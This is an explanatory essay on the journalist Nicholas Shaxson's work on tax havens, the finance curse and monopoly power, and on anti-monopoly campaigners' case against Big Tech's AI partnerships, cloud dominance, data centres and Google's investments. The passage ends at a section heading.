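# Nicholas Shaxson on monopoly power, Big Tech and artificial intelligence

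## From tax havens to monopolies: Shaxson's career and ideas up to January 2024

Nicholas Shaxson is a British journalist and author who has written about African oil, tax havens, the financial sector and monopolies. His books are *Poisoned Wells* (2007), *Treasure Islands* (2011) and *The Finance Curse* (2018). In 2021 he co-founded the Balanced Economy Project, a campaign group that wants governments to break up or restrain dominant companies. He stepped back from it in 2024 to write a book on market power, which is a firm's ability to set prices or terms without losing enough business to deter it. His author page on ProMarket, a competition-policy site, gives the book's publication year as 2026. The Carr-Ryan Center for Human Rights at Harvard lists him as a Technology and Human Rights Fellow for 2025–26. His work on technology companies, including submissions on AI partnerships from his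 time at the Balanced Economy Project and a 2025 paper on Google, draws much of its argument from his earlier writing on oil and banks.

### Oil and tax havens

In the early 1990s Shaxson reported from Luanda for Reuters and the *Financial Times* during the Angolan civil war. Angola had oil and diamonds, but most of its people were destitute. Academics were starting to describe a "resource curse", in which countries rich in minerals tend to be poorer, more corrupt and more violent than comparable countries without them. Shaxson (2023) recalled in *Nick Shaxson leaving the Tax Justice Network* how this worked. Oil money enters through the president, and politics becomes a contest for shares of it. Educated people leave farming and government for oil jobs. Local prices rise until local producers cannot compete with imports. In Luanda's Roque Santeiro market, a plump Brazilian chicken could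 cost less than a scrawny Angolan one. His book *Poisoned Wells* traces the pattern through six oil states, including Nigeria and São Tomé.

In 2006 John Christensen telephoned Shaxson. Christensen, a former economic adviser to the tax haven of Jersey, had since helped set up a campaign group called the Tax Justice Network and wanted a writer. Shaxson joined in 2007 on a part-time contract, as the second of two paid staff, and wrote *Treasure Islands*. Christensen had persuaded him that the biggest tax havens were arguably Britain and the United States, and that havens were about more than tax. In *Tackling global tax havens* (2019), Shaxson defines them with two words, "escape" and "elsewhere", meaning that people move money abroad to escape whatever rules they dislike at home.

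Shaxson has acknowledged that the network had little detailed evidence in those years beyond some basic measurements, its own investigations and Christensen's inside knowledge. "What we had at the time was a story," he wrote, and he thinks academics later confirmed it. The thesis also came before the measurement for the two big numbers in his later work, £4.5 trillion for the cost of finance and 50% for the markups of giant companies.

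### The finance curse

Christensen and Shaxson developed the thesis of the finance curse, which is that a financial sector grown beyond a useful size makes its host country poorer. Shaxson writes in *The Finance Curse* (2018) that Christensen read his articles about Angola while working in Jersey and kept thinking, "But this is Jersey!" They then extended the parallel to Britain, where banking assets were around 50% of GDP for a century before 1970 and reached 500% by 2006.

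Both men accept that an economy needs payments, savings, insurance and credit, and that more of them makes it richer up to some point. They argue that beyond that point finance harms the rest of the economy. The City of London, as Britain's financial industry is known, pays more than laboratories, engineering firms or ministries can, so able people go there. Shaxson even blames this drain for Britain's recent run of poor prime ministers, though that is hard to test. Money flowing into the City also pushes up house prices and other local costs, and exporters suffer much as Angolan farmers did. Industries that close while finance is growing do not simply reopen when it shrinks, so a bust does not undo the damage. Christensen, Shaxson and Wigan (2016) draw the same parallel with oil states in an academic article also called *The Finance Curse*.

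The channel that matters most for his later work is wealth extraction, meaning profit that comes from taking a larger share of what other people produce. In written evidence to Parliament on regional inequality, Shaxson and Christensen gave the example of a police training centre in East Kilbride, which private investors financed and the state pays for over 26 years. Official data put its capital value at £17 million and the payments at £111 million. They estimated that the bill would have been £35–50 million if the government had borrowed the money itself at 5%. The comparison covers only capital costs, and contracts of this kind commonly pay for upkeep as well, so the true excess is smaller than these figures suggest. Above the centre were layers of holding companies, nearly all of them at one address beside Tower Bridge. Shaxson and Christensen acknowledged that such structures can also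 be useful, for example for pooling resources.

Oil and finance also affect politics. A ruler who lives off oil has no need to bargain with taxpayers. The effect in Britain is milder. Politicians fear that bankers will leave for Singapore or Geneva, so they keep taxes low and rules light in the name of national "competitiveness". Shaxson calls the result "country capture". He returned to the subject in *Tax havens meet monopoly power*, a piece for his anti-monopoly newsletter. He answers the threat of bankers leaving by arguing that a country with too much finance gains when some of it goes, and can therefore tax and regulate without waiting for other countries. This argument holds only if the country's financial sector is in fact too big.

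### The £4.5 trillion estimate

In 2017 Shaxson and Christensen talked to the American economists Gerald Epstein and Juan Montecino about estimating the damage to Britain, as the two economists had done for the United States. This led to Baker, Epstein and Montecino's *The UK's Finance Curse* (2018), which puts the loss between 1995 and 2015 at £4.5 trillion. That is about two and a half years of national output or, by Shaxson's figure, £170,000 per household.

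The larger part, £2,700 billion, is "misallocation", the growth that Britain lost because finance drew people and capital away from better uses. For this the economists borrowed an equation from studies of many countries. It relates the growth of GDP per head, g, to the ratio of private credit to GDP, C:

$$g = \beta_1 C + \beta_2 C^2 + \text{other factors}$$

The studies find that β₁ is positive and β₂ is negative, so the curve is an upside-down U, and more credit raises growth up to a peak and lowers it beyond that. The peak is at C = −β₁/(2β₂), around 90 to 100% of GDP. British credit averaged 160% of GDP. Baker and colleagues calculated how much faster Britain would have grown with credit at the peak level, added that difference to actual growth each year, and summed the gap between the hypothetical and actual paths.

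The other £1,800 billion is the cost of the 2008 financial crisis. Britain's economy had grown by about 2.8% a year from 1980 to 2007. At that pace, output would have reached £2.1 trillion in 2015, but it was £1.8 trillion. The yearly shortfalls add up to the £1,800 billion. The economists left another £680 billion of excess pay and profits out of the headline figure because foreign customers may have borne much of it.

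Both parts rest on strong assumptions. For the crisis figure, Baker and colleagues attribute Britain's entire shortfall from its old trend to finance, including the effects of government austerity, which they defend as part of the crisis. They also assume that the trend could have continued, although it ended in a credit boom. The misallocation figure is less reliable. In the equation, the penalty grows with the square of the distance from the peak, so moving the peak from 90% to 100% of GDP, with β₂ unchanged, cuts Britain's yearly loss by about a quarter. The curve is also an average over many countries, and Britain may not follow it.

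Economists dispute the curve itself. Cline (2015), in *Too Much Finance, or Statistical Illusion*, argued that the studies behind it may mistake correlation for cause. Rich countries, for instance, tend to have slow growth and a lot of bank credit, but neither necessarily causes the other. Berkes, Panizza and Arcand (2015), who had produced one of the main studies, replied that their result was robust but acknowledged that the links between finance and growth needed more work.

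The size of the British number surprised Baker and colleagues too. Misallocation came to 147% of a year's GDP in Britain and at most 22% in the United States, and they called for further research into the difference. Shaxson called the numbers conservative in his book, but he and Christensen were more careful in their evidence to Parliament, writing that the total "clearly needs further investigation in Britain's case". Later uses of the total tend to omit such caveats. Tax Research UK's *The finance curse* (2025), for example, gives the cost as "at least £4.5 trillion". It is safer to treat the total as what the thesis would imply if the international curve held for Britain.

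A columnist at *The Economist* rejected the thesis outright in October 2018, in *The notion that the City needs to shrink is gathering momentum*. The columnist noted that British GDP per head had grown faster than the rich-country average since the City's deregulation in 1986, and that manufacturing's share of output began to fall in the 1950s, when financial regulation was very strict. Shaxson had compared levels rather than growth rates, pointing out that Britain remains poorer per head than its northern European neighbours. These observations can both be true, and neither shows how Britain would have done with a smaller City. The columnist conceded that finance may play some part in the country's competition problem, because investment bankers earn fees when companies merge and Britain has 50% more mergers than America relative to the size of its economy. The columnist proposed tighter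 antitrust policy as the remedy.

### Monopoly in "The Finance Curse"

Antitrust, which Europeans usually call competition policy, is the law and enforcement that limit market power. Shaxson explains where the word comes from in the first chapter of *The Finance Curse*. American corporations could not at first do business across state lines, so John D. Rockefeller put his Standard Oil companies under one trust, through which he came to control over 90% of the oil refined in the United States. The journalist Ida Tarbell exposed his methods, and in 1911 the authorities broke Standard Oil into 34 companies.

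The chapter's theory comes from Thorstein Veblen, an economist of Tarbell's time. Veblen held that big businesses often get rich by "sabotage", holding back output or obstructing rivals, because real competition lowers prices and raises wages. Shaxson considers monopoly one of the most important methods of sabotage and tells readers they are right to think of Amazon. He also mocks the argument, in notes Mark Zuckerberg brought to a US Senate hearing in April 2018, that breaking up American technology companies would strengthen Chinese ones. Shaxson sees this as the City's "competitiveness" argument applied to a different industry.

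In the same chapter, Shaxson describes tax havens as another form of sabotage. A multinational might produce a container of bananas in Ecuador for $1,000 and sell it in Wales for $3,000. It can pass the sale on paper through a subsidiary in Panama, so that the $2,000 profit appears where it is untaxed. A small domestic competitor cannot afford this arrangement, so the multinational gains an advantage without growing or shipping bananas any more efficiently. In *If tax havens scare you, monopolies should too. And vice versa*, Shaxson (2019) therefore called for a "Tax Justice Network for monopolies" in Europe.

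### The Balanced Economy Project

Late in 2020 Barry Lynn, a leading figure in the new American antitrust movement, sent the article to Michelle Meagher, a British competition lawyer, and she and Shaxson began working together almost at once. Tax Justice Network's *A new anti-monopoly initiative opens today* (2021) announced their newsletter, *The Counterbalance*, and gave as the motive that the American revival of anti-monopoly thinking had barely spread abroad. In the first edition, the founders listed the industries they thought dominant firms were squeezing, from agriculture and digital technology to eyewear and cheerleading. Bou Mansour, in *Nicholas Shaxson to lead new anti-monopoly organisation*, names Shaxson and Meagher as co-founders of the organisation that followed, which the Tax Justice Network incubated and partly funded.

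Their main target is the "consumer welfare" doctrine. The American lawyer Robert Bork argued in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978) that authorities should consider only the efficiency of companies and the interests of consumers, which in practice has mostly meant prices. In a talk at Yale, included in the Tax Justice Network's podcast *Monopolies and market power*, Shaxson summed up the doctrine as an instruction to "stop worrying about power".

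The group's demands appear most fully in *Taken, not earned* (2024), by Shaxson and his colleague Claire Godfrey. The Balanced Economy Project published it that January with SOMO, Global Justice Now and LobbyControl, to coincide with the World Economic Forum in Davos. Shaxson and Godfrey want governments to break up dominant firms or, where that would do more harm than good, take them into public ownership or regulate them as utilities. They also call for new trade and investment treaties and curbs on corporate lobbying.

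Shaxson and Godfrey's most specific proposal concerns merger control, in which an authority reviews acquisitions and can clear them, clear them with conditions or block them. They would require the companies to prove that a merger benefits society, whereas the authority now has to prove that it would do harm. They cite a count by Brianna Rock of the Hertie School in Berlin, which found that of 6,462 mergers notified to the European Commission from 2004 on, the Commission prohibited 14 and companies abandoned another 30 after an investigation, or 0.7% in total. That rate is strikingly low, but it is weak evidence of laxity because it leaves out mergers that the Commission cleared with conditions and those that companies never proposed because they expected a refusal. It also doesn't show how many of the rest did harm.

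### "Taken, not earned"

Shaxson and Godfrey's central claim is that the world's richest people owe their fortunes largely to monopoly power. They call a firm a monopoly if it has significant and enduring market power and can act without considering competitors, customers, workers or even governments. They say many regulators use this definition, but the European court ruling in their endnotes mentions only competitors, customers and consumers, so including workers and governments goes beyond that ruling.

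They range widely, over wages, climate change and the €155 million a year that the 20 largest companies spend on lobbying in Brussels and Washington. AI comes up only in passing, mainly in a warning that it will "supercharge" the harms Big Tech already does. Most of the new evidence concerns markups. A markup is the gap between price and cost, as a percentage of cost:

$$\text{markup} = \frac{\text{revenue} - \text{cost of goods sold}}{\text{cost of goods sold}}$$

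If a product costs $10 to make, a firm that sells it for $12.50 has a markup of 25%, and a firm that can charge $15 has a markup of 50%. Shaxson and Godfrey call the extra $2.50 a private tax, which customers pay to the owners of the stronger firm.

They took company accounts from the Worldscope database, ranked the firms by stock-market value each year, and averaged the markups within each group. The 2022 sample included 33,953 firms.

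| Average markup | Top 20 firms | Top 100 firms | Bottom half of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2022 | 43.8% | 42.5% | 23.7% |
| 2018–2022 | 50.6% | 47.9% | 25.1% |
| 2020–2022 | 51.4% | 50.0% | 25.0% |

The giants charge about twice the markup of the comparison group, and their markup has risen while the comparison group's has hardly changed. The comparison group is the lower half, by market value, of firms with a recorded market value. About two thirds of the firms in the database dropped out because they had none, so corner shops and family businesses are mostly absent. Shaxson and Godfrey think many of the missing firms do even worse.

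### What a high markup means

A firm can have a high markup of this kind and still make no profit. Suppose the firm that charges $15 sells a million units that cost $10 each. It has $5 million left, and if it spent that much on developing the product, it has earned nothing, though its markup is still 50%. Cost of goods sold generally leaves out research, marketing and head-office expenses, which are the main costs in software, medicines and chip design. Shaxson and Godfrey's list of the largest companies includes many such businesses, among them Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia, Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk. They report that Big Tech markups once came close to 1,000%, but a copy of a program costs almost nothing to make, so a figure like that means little without the cost of writing the program. A firm may also charge more because its product is better.

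The ranking also creates a problem because investors pay more for companies with high profit margins, as Shaxson and Godfrey observe. Anyone who picks the most valuable firms each year is therefore partly picking the firms with high markups, and some gap between the top and bottom of the ranking would appear even if no firm had a monopoly.

Shaxson and Godfrey concede part of this. They write in an endnote that markups differ between industries for reasons other than market power, and are low in ordinary shops and high in big tech, but they don't correct their averages for this. They cite other economists for support, mainly Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger, who used different methods and found that average markups rose from 10–20% in 1980 to roughly 60% in Europe and 80% in the United States (Shaxson and Godfrey read the recent figures off a chart by eye). These findings support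 the claim that markups have risen more than the claim that monopoly explains their level. The choice of data also matters. Thomas Philippon had found smaller markups in Europe than in America and credited stricter European enforcement. Eeckhout replied that a database with longer coverage showed much the same rise on both continents.

Eeckhout has a different reply to those who attribute the rise to technology. In an interview with *The Counterbalance*, he accepted that technological change can produce dominance, as mergers can, and argued that antitrust in a broad sense should deal with the consequences either way. This fits the life cycle that Shaxson and Godfrey describe, in which a company first wins customers with a better product, then fortifies its position, and finally raises prices or lets quality slide. On that view, starting with a superior product does not excuse what a company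 does later. But someone has to establish which stage a given company has reached, and an average over 20 firms from a dozen industries cannot show that. A comparison within one industry that counted research as a cost would come closer, as would a record of prices before and after a merger. Shaxson has since moved some way towards this kind of evidence. Writing on ProMarket with Aline Blankertz, Todd Davies and Justine Haekens, he argued that the European Commission should use accounting and financial analysis to recognise when a firm is exploiting its market power.

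## The case on AI, cloud computing and chips, from 2023

*Taken, not earned* contains little about AI, but in the month it appeared the Balanced Economy Project also signed two submissions to competition authorities about Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In May 2024 it supported a third, about deals with three other developers. All three submissions concern AI partnerships, which are investment or supply deals between a Big Tech firm and an AI developer that stop short of a takeover. The campaigners feared that the companies that already dominated cloud computing would use such deals to dominate AI too.

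### The AI supply chain

An AI product depends on several layers of suppliers, starting with chips. Nvidia designs most of the processors that developers use to train large models, and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them. In late 2023, Tech Policy Press' *The AI Supply Chain* described Nvidia's position as a near monopoly and put TSMC's market share at 90%. *Compute Concentration and Systemic Risk in the Digital Economy*, from the London research institute BISI, gives a similar account.

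Developers mostly rent these chips from cloud companies, which run data centres and sell computing over the internet. The largest are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google. Microsoft had about 25% of the world market in early 2024. Britain's market is more concentrated. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found in 2025 that AWS and Microsoft each received 30–40% of cloud spending there, according to the Balanced Economy Project's *Big Finance and Big Tech are Looting the AI Boom*.

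Developers also need data, and Economic Policy's *AI monopolies* argues that Google, Microsoft and Meta have an advantage because they can train on data that newcomers can't access. With chips and data, a developer can build a foundation model, a large AI model on which many products run. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the leading ones. Applications such as Microsoft's Office and GitHub are at the top of the chain and reach customers directly.

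A company can use its power in one layer to gain power in the next. A cloud company can offer a developer scarce computing in return for shares, exclusive business or early access to its models. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* attributes OpenAI's and Anthropic's deals with Microsoft and Amazon to the developers' need for computing. Companies can use control of data in the same way. For years, Microsoft gave smaller search engines access to its Bing index. Montoya (2025), in *Microsoft’s Monopoly on Bing Search Data*, argues that Microsoft now uses its control of that data to push customers towards its cloud and AI services.

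Foreclosure means shutting rivals out of supplies or customers, or worsening their terms. A firm needs an incentive to do this as well as the ability. If Microsoft refused to rent computing power to a rival of its Copilot assistant, it would lose the rental income, and it would gain overall only if enough of the rival's customers switched to Copilot. Control of a layer is therefore a good reason to investigate a company, but it doesn't prove harm.

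### Three submissions in 2024

Seven organisations wrote to the CMA on 8 January 2024, while it was looking into whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI amounted to a merger. They included the Balanced Economy Project, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) and the free-speech group ARTICLE 19. ARTICLE 19's *Submission to CMA on Microsoft-OpenAI “partnership” merger inquiry* (2024) argues that Microsoft's influence went far beyond the $13 billion it had reportedly invested. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, so it could shut rival cloud providers out of OpenAI's business, and it seemed to have privileged access to OpenAI's technology.

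The main evidence was a crisis in November 2023, when OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft reportedly pressed the board to take him back, then offered jobs to Altman and every other employee. The board gave in and reinstated him, and Microsoft received a non-voting observer's seat on the new board. The signatories concluded that Microsoft "ultimately pulls the strings" on critical decisions. The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, because Microsoft's offer worked only when OpenAI's staff were ready to leave. Microsoft's influence in one crisis also doesn't show that it controls what OpenAI builds or charges.

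The groups gave the CMA 22 questions to pursue, including what OpenAI paid for computing and whether Microsoft could see its source code and training data. Some were about what they called a "reverse killer acquisition". In an ordinary killer acquisition, a company buys a rival and shuts down its product, while in the reverse version the buyer stops developing its own product because it can use the other firm's. Microsoft had ended support for its assistant Cortana in 2023, and the groups wanted to know what else it had dropped.

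On 30 January ten organisations, again including the Balanced Economy Project, sent an expanded version to the European Commission. ICCL's *Submission to European Commission on Microsoft-OpenAI “partnership” merger inquiry* (2024) adds that the companies faced a legal dilemma. If Microsoft had "decisive influence" over OpenAI, the deal was a merger that the Commission could review. If the two were separate companies, as they maintained, their exclusive terms might breach Article 101 of the EU treaty, which bans agreements that restrict competition. The companies could still avoid both outcomes, because the Commission would have to prove that the terms actually restricted competition.

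The May submission, ARTICLE 19's *CMA’s invitation to comment on AI partnerships and other arrangements* (2024), covers three more deals. Microsoft had hired most of the staff of Inflection, a chatbot developer, and licensed its models for $620 million. It had also invested €15 million in Mistral, a French developer known for open models, which launched a closed one on the day the companies announced the deal. Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic, which made AWS its main cloud provider and apparently agreed to train on Amazon's chips. The Balanced Economy Project had a smaller role this time. The submission lists it as "supporting" and notes that it did not seek formal interested-party status, but the project's own announcement, *Civil society submission to the UK’s CMA on dangerous AI partnerships*, says it "co-signed".

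The groups' most interesting evidence is an email exchange from June 2019, released in the American case against Google. Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, complained that the company was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied that this was why he wanted to invest in OpenAI. The groups read the exchange as an admission that Microsoft was buying technology it had failed to build itself. But the emails fit equally well with the view that Microsoft, by paying to catch up, may have given the leader more competition.

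The groups asked the CMA to investigate each deal in Phase 1, the first stage of a merger review, and to unwind any it found anticompetitive. They expected that authorities would soon need structural remedies, which change ownership, along with forced licensing and rules requiring powerful suppliers to serve everyone on fair terms.

### What the authorities decided

None of the merger reviews led to a remedy.

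| Deal | Authority | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Mistral | CMA, May 2024 | Not a merger it could review | Microsoft had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft–OpenAI | European Commission, June 2024 | Not a merger | Microsoft had not gained lasting control |
| Microsoft–Inflection | CMA, September 2024 | A merger, but no serious threat to competition | Inflection was a weak competitor |
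| Amazon–Anthropic | CMA, September 2024 | Not a merger it could review | Anthropic's UK sales and the firms' combined market share were too small |
| Microsoft–OpenAI | CMA, March 2025 | Not a merger it could review | Microsoft's influence had not grown into control |

The CMA agreed with the campaigners that hiring a team and licensing its technology could count as a merger, and that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. But British merger control applies when influence rises to a higher level, and the CMA concluded that Microsoft's had not. According to ICCL, Germany's competition authority had also found that Microsoft gained influence in 2019, but the deal fell below a German threshold for notification.

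The decisions therefore give some support to the complaint that partnerships can escape merger law, but less to the claim that these partnerships did harm, because most of the reviews ended before the authority considered harm. The CMA considered it only for Inflection, where it disagreed with the campaigners, who had called the deal a killer acquisition of a potential rival. The Commission left open the possibility of an antitrust case over the exclusive terms between Microsoft and OpenAI.

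### Shaxson's own writing on AI

The submissions don't name individual authors, so they are evidence of what the organisation backed while Shaxson was there, not of what he wrote. His fullest signed statement on AI appears to be a few passages in *Breaking Up the Giants of Harm* (Shaxson and Godfrey, 2024), a Balanced Economy Project report from July of that year on break-ups in general. Shaxson and Godfrey write that Big Tech is "fast locking down" AI, which will strengthen surveillance-based advertising, and that its rush into AI and finance could create some of the most dangerous monopolies. For the claim about AI, they cite a report by the Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group that also signed the submissions, and they offer no evidence of their own on the AI market.

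Shaxson and Godfrey propose separating the layers of the technology industry. At a minimum, they want different companies to own data, store it and analyse it, with AI counted as analysis. For Google, this would presumably mean separating the Gemini models from both the cloud business and the data that Google collects. They don't discuss how a separated AI company would pay for computing, the problem that led OpenAI and Anthropic into partnerships.

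Shaxson returned briefly to AI a year later in *Google's hidden empire*, a paper mainly about Google's acquisitions and investments. Blankertz, Rock and Shaxson (2025) argue that AI makes vertical integration, the ownership of several stages of a supply chain, a more pressing concern. They note that the European Commission never reviewed Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind, the British laboratory that later developed Gemini.

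### The argument for antitrust in AI governance

If Shaxson and Godfrey's general argument for break-ups holds for AI, it would put antitrust at the centre of AI policy. They compare rules on a giant company's behaviour to sandcastles facing the tide, because such rules leave the company's power in place. A regulator has to police, for years, a firm that knows far more about its own systems than the regulator does. A break-up that separates a marketplace from a shop competing on it removes the conflict of interest in one step.

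Dominant firms can also weaken the rules themselves. The Balanced Economy Project's *Fourteen reasons to break up dominant firms*, which Shaxson wrote with the lawyer Laurel Kilgour before the AI boom, explains why such firms have more reason than others to lobby. A firm in a competitive industry shares the benefit of a favourable law with its rivals, while a monopolist keeps all of it and has spare profits to spend on lobbying. Shaxson and Godfrey see a current example in the Tony Blair Institute, which has argued that competition policy should be "comfortable" with AI businesses growing into giants. They say technology companies substantially fund the institute. That funding is a reason to read its advice with care, but it doesn't show that the advice is wrong.

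The May 2024 submission adds an argument about timing. Google was spending more than $20 billion a year on deals that made its search engine the default on phones and browsers, and by the time the American government sued, its position was very hard to undo. ARTICLE 19 and the other groups wanted the CMA to act on AI before the same thing happened. Acting early is easier than acting late if the authority picks the right target, but it has to judge from less evidence which young companies will matter and what would have become of them without the deal.

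The submission's two historical precedents are better evidence for forced licensing and equal access than for a forced break-up. In 1956 the American telephone monopoly AT&T settled an antitrust case by agreeing to stay out of computing and to license more than 7,000 patents to other companies for free. A study that the groups cite found that patenting rose by 25% over five years in the affected fields, compared with similar ones, mainly because of small and new firms. But AT&T was not broken up until the 1980s. The other precedent is Openreach, the British broadband network, which had to serve BT's competitors on the same terms as the rest of BT but remained part of the BT group. Shaxson and Godfrey accept that separation within a company can be useful, but call it "breakup-lite" and warn that governments often choose it because it is politically easier.

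Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), two American law professors, also want anti-monopoly policy to govern AI, but they prefer rules set in advance to antitrust cases. Such rules can require a cloud company to treat all its customers alike, or keep it out of the layer of the industry above it, without a regulator first having to prove an abuse. Shaxson and Godfrey also recommend broad legal prohibitions as an alternative to slow court cases, modelled on the 1933 American law that separated ordinary banking from investment banking.

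### Is AI already competitive?

Many economists and lawyers think there is no monopoly to break. Barnett (2026) finds little basis for antitrust intervention at this stage, because the large platforms compete with one another across the whole supply chain and with specialists in each layer. *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn’t*, from ICLE, a law-and-economics centre generally sceptical of antitrust intervention, points out that regulators have investigated for several years and that lasting market power remains hard to find.

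Suppose that training a model costs F and each answer costs c. One company that gives Q answers has an average cost of F/Q + c. If two companies each train a model and share the customers equally, the average is 2F/Q + c. Because the second company's training is a wasteful duplication, some economists infer that AI is a natural monopoly, an industry that one firm can serve most cheaply. Goldstein and Salib reject that conclusion in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026). The formula gives one reason to doubt it, since the extra cost per answer, F/Q, shrinks as use grows, and competition may be worth more than that cost.

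Shaxson and Godfrey reply to the efficiency argument in general terms. They accept that aircraft makers and railways need to be large, but argue that most dominant firms outgrew their economies of scale long ago. They don't show this for the training of AI models, where developers have spent more with each generation. In *Fourteen reasons*, Shaxson and Kilgour also answer people who expect new technology to displace dominant firms. They recall that American regulators let Google buy the advertising firm AdMob because the regulators thought Apple would soon disrupt the market, which it didn't do.

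OpenAI and Anthropic are a better test. In January 2024 the signatories wrote that these firms might in time have threatened Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but that "this is not the path we are on". They were wrong about the models, because by late 2026 both firms were among the leading developers and earned large revenues.

They were closer to the truth about dependence. Both firms rely on huge computing contracts, so part of what they earn goes to the companies that own the data centres. But the firms can now choose between suppliers. For example, Schneier on Security's *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* (2026) describes a data centre in Michigan that OpenAI is backing with Oracle, which competes with Microsoft in cloud computing.

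The partnerships may even have created these challengers. If the authorities had unwound the deals in 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic might have become more independent, or they might have run out of computing power. The evidence doesn't show which would have happened, but it does count against the prediction that Big Tech would absorb them. Chip and cloud companies could still collect much of the profit.

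### Competition and safety

Some people who worry about dangerous AI have the opposite concern, that there is too much competition. A developer racing its rivals may cut short its safety tests to release a model first, and splitting up large companies could add more racers. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, recommends competition partly because it pushes both established firms and start-ups to innovate, but that push is a drawback if the pace of development is itself the danger.

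Shaxson has answered this objection for other industries but not, in these works, for AI. He and Godfrey acknowledge that a company can win customers by using child labour or skimping on environmental protection, and they want strong public rules to accompany any break-up. The Balanced Economy Project's *Can breaking up big tech firms tackle disinformation and hate speech?* compares the fear to the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who splits a runaway broom and then faces many. For pollution the remedy is familiar, because a government can set one limit for all the new companies. Safety rules for AI are harder to write, since tests for dangerous behaviour are still unreliable. That is a reason to have workable rules before a break-up. But a few very large companies are already racing, so leaving them intact would not stop the race, and smaller firms might have less power to block the rules.

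Antitrust law could also obstruct safety agreements. If the leading developers agreed to delay a dangerous model, they would be competitors agreeing to limit what they sell, which is the kind of conduct Article 101 is meant to prevent. The January 2024 submission to the Commission relies on the same article against Microsoft and OpenAI. EU law does exempt some agreements whose benefits outweigh the restriction, and sharing information about a security flaw is much easier to defend than a joint delay. Neither the submissions nor *Breaking Up the Giants of Harm* discusses how to keep such agreements legal, though an exemption that let governments supervise them would be compatible with Shaxson's approach.

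### "Licensed to Loot"

The Balanced Economy Project continued to work on AI after Shaxson left. Its report *Licensed to Loot*, published in spring 2026, shifts the focus from partnerships to data centres and their financing. Like *The Finance Curse*, it describes governments competing to please a powerful industry, but it is the organisation's work, not his.

The report's introduction, reproduced in beSpacific's *Licensed to Loot*, calls the data-centre boom "a manufactured investment cycle" that consumer demand did not create. The Balanced Economy Project argues that Nvidia, TSMC, AWS, Microsoft and Google control the supply chain, partly through deals with OpenAI and Anthropic, while asset managers supply capital from pensions and sovereign wealth funds. Blackstone held over $70 billion in data-centre assets in 2024 and planned another $100 billion. BlackRock formed a partnership with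 Microsoft and Nvidia to raise up to $100 billion. The Project's announcement of the report, also titled *Licensed to Loot*, warns that investors need quick returns because the hardware becomes obsolete in three years.

The claim about demand is too sweeping, since developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic do have paying customers. It is unclear whether those customers will pay enough to cover the cost of what companies are building, and the Bank of England had already warned in 2025 that AI companies' share prices looked "materially stretched". Some of the demand is circular, since a cloud company that invests in a developer gets part of the money back as payment for computing.

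The electricity use of data centres is easier to establish. They used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024, and the organisation expects them to use more than all Irish households by 2027. It cites a projection that their power demand in Britain will rise from 1.5 gigawatts to over 8 by 2030. It also reports that requests for grid connections rose from 41 to 125 gigawatts in seven months. These requests are a poor guide to future consumption, because developers can apply for connections they never use, and the total is far above Britain's peak demand.

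The organisation wants governments to break up concentrated ownership of AI infrastructure, to make investors disclose what they own and to stop relying on single suppliers for public services. Until regulation catches up, it calls for a "conditional moratorium" on approvals of new large data centres. National rules might succeed where local campaigns fail. Schneier on Security reports that American opponents of data centres mostly stop speculative projects that were unlikely to go ahead anyway, while well-funded ones get through. In Saline township, Michigan, officials voted against a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle, but the developers sued and won a settlement that let them build.

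A moratorium could also strengthen the firms that the organisation wants to break up. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already have large data centres, and a pause would stop newcomers from building competing ones. The existing owners could then charge more as computing became scarcer. To prevent this, the conditions would have to give smaller cloud companies a way into the market.

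## Google's acquisitions and investments: the 2025 study and its attack on merger economics

Shaxson, Aline Blankertz and Brianna Rock published *Google's hidden empire* in November 2025, while Google was seeking approval to buy the cybersecurity firm Wiz. Blankertz, the lead author, works for Rebalance Now, a German anti-monopoly group, and according to ProMarket she was at the economic consultancy Oxera until 2022. The three argue that Google has extended its reach through thousands of small deals that no authority examines. They also argue that the economics that authorities use to judge mergers led them to approve large deals they should have stopped. The new data bear only on the small deals, and the argument about economics depends on two case studies, DoubleClick and Fitbit.

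### What the study counted

Blankertz and colleagues took their data from PitchBook, a commercial database of start-up funding and other private deals. They covered the five Big Tech firms and the subsidiaries that PitchBook lists for each. PitchBook generally records an acquisition when control of a company changes hands. Its "investments" category is much broader and includes minority stakes (15% of the voting shares, for example), grants, support in kind and places in accelerators, programmes that offer start-ups benefits such as mentoring and office space, often in return for shares.

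Google's acquisitions fell from 39 in 2014 to 3 in 2024, while those of the other four firms together fell from 57 to 9. Google's investments rose from 20 in 2010 to a peak of 743 in 2022, then fell to 608 in 2024. Until 2016, Microsoft invested in more companies each year than Google did. Since 2018, Google has made more investments each year than the other four combined.

| Company | Recorded investments | Share of total |
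|---|---|---|
| Google | 5,899 | 61.7% |
| Microsoft | 2,246 | 23.5% |
| Amazon | 1,096 | 11.5% |
| Meta | 267 | 2.8% |
| Apple | 48 | 0.5% |
| Total | 9,556 | 100% |

Adding more than 250 acquisitions to this gives the headline figure of over 6,000 companies. The European Commission has reviewed four of those acquisitions since 2004. It cleared DoubleClick, Motorola Mobility and Photomath without conditions, and Fitbit with conditions. It never reviewed the purchase of DeepMind, or that of the security firm Mandiant for $5.4 billion. One reason is that the thresholds for review depend on turnover, and a young company can be very important before it sells much. DeepMind, which later worked on Gemini, is better evidence of neglect than the review rate of below 2% alone, since many of the 250 companies were probably small.

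### Is it an empire?

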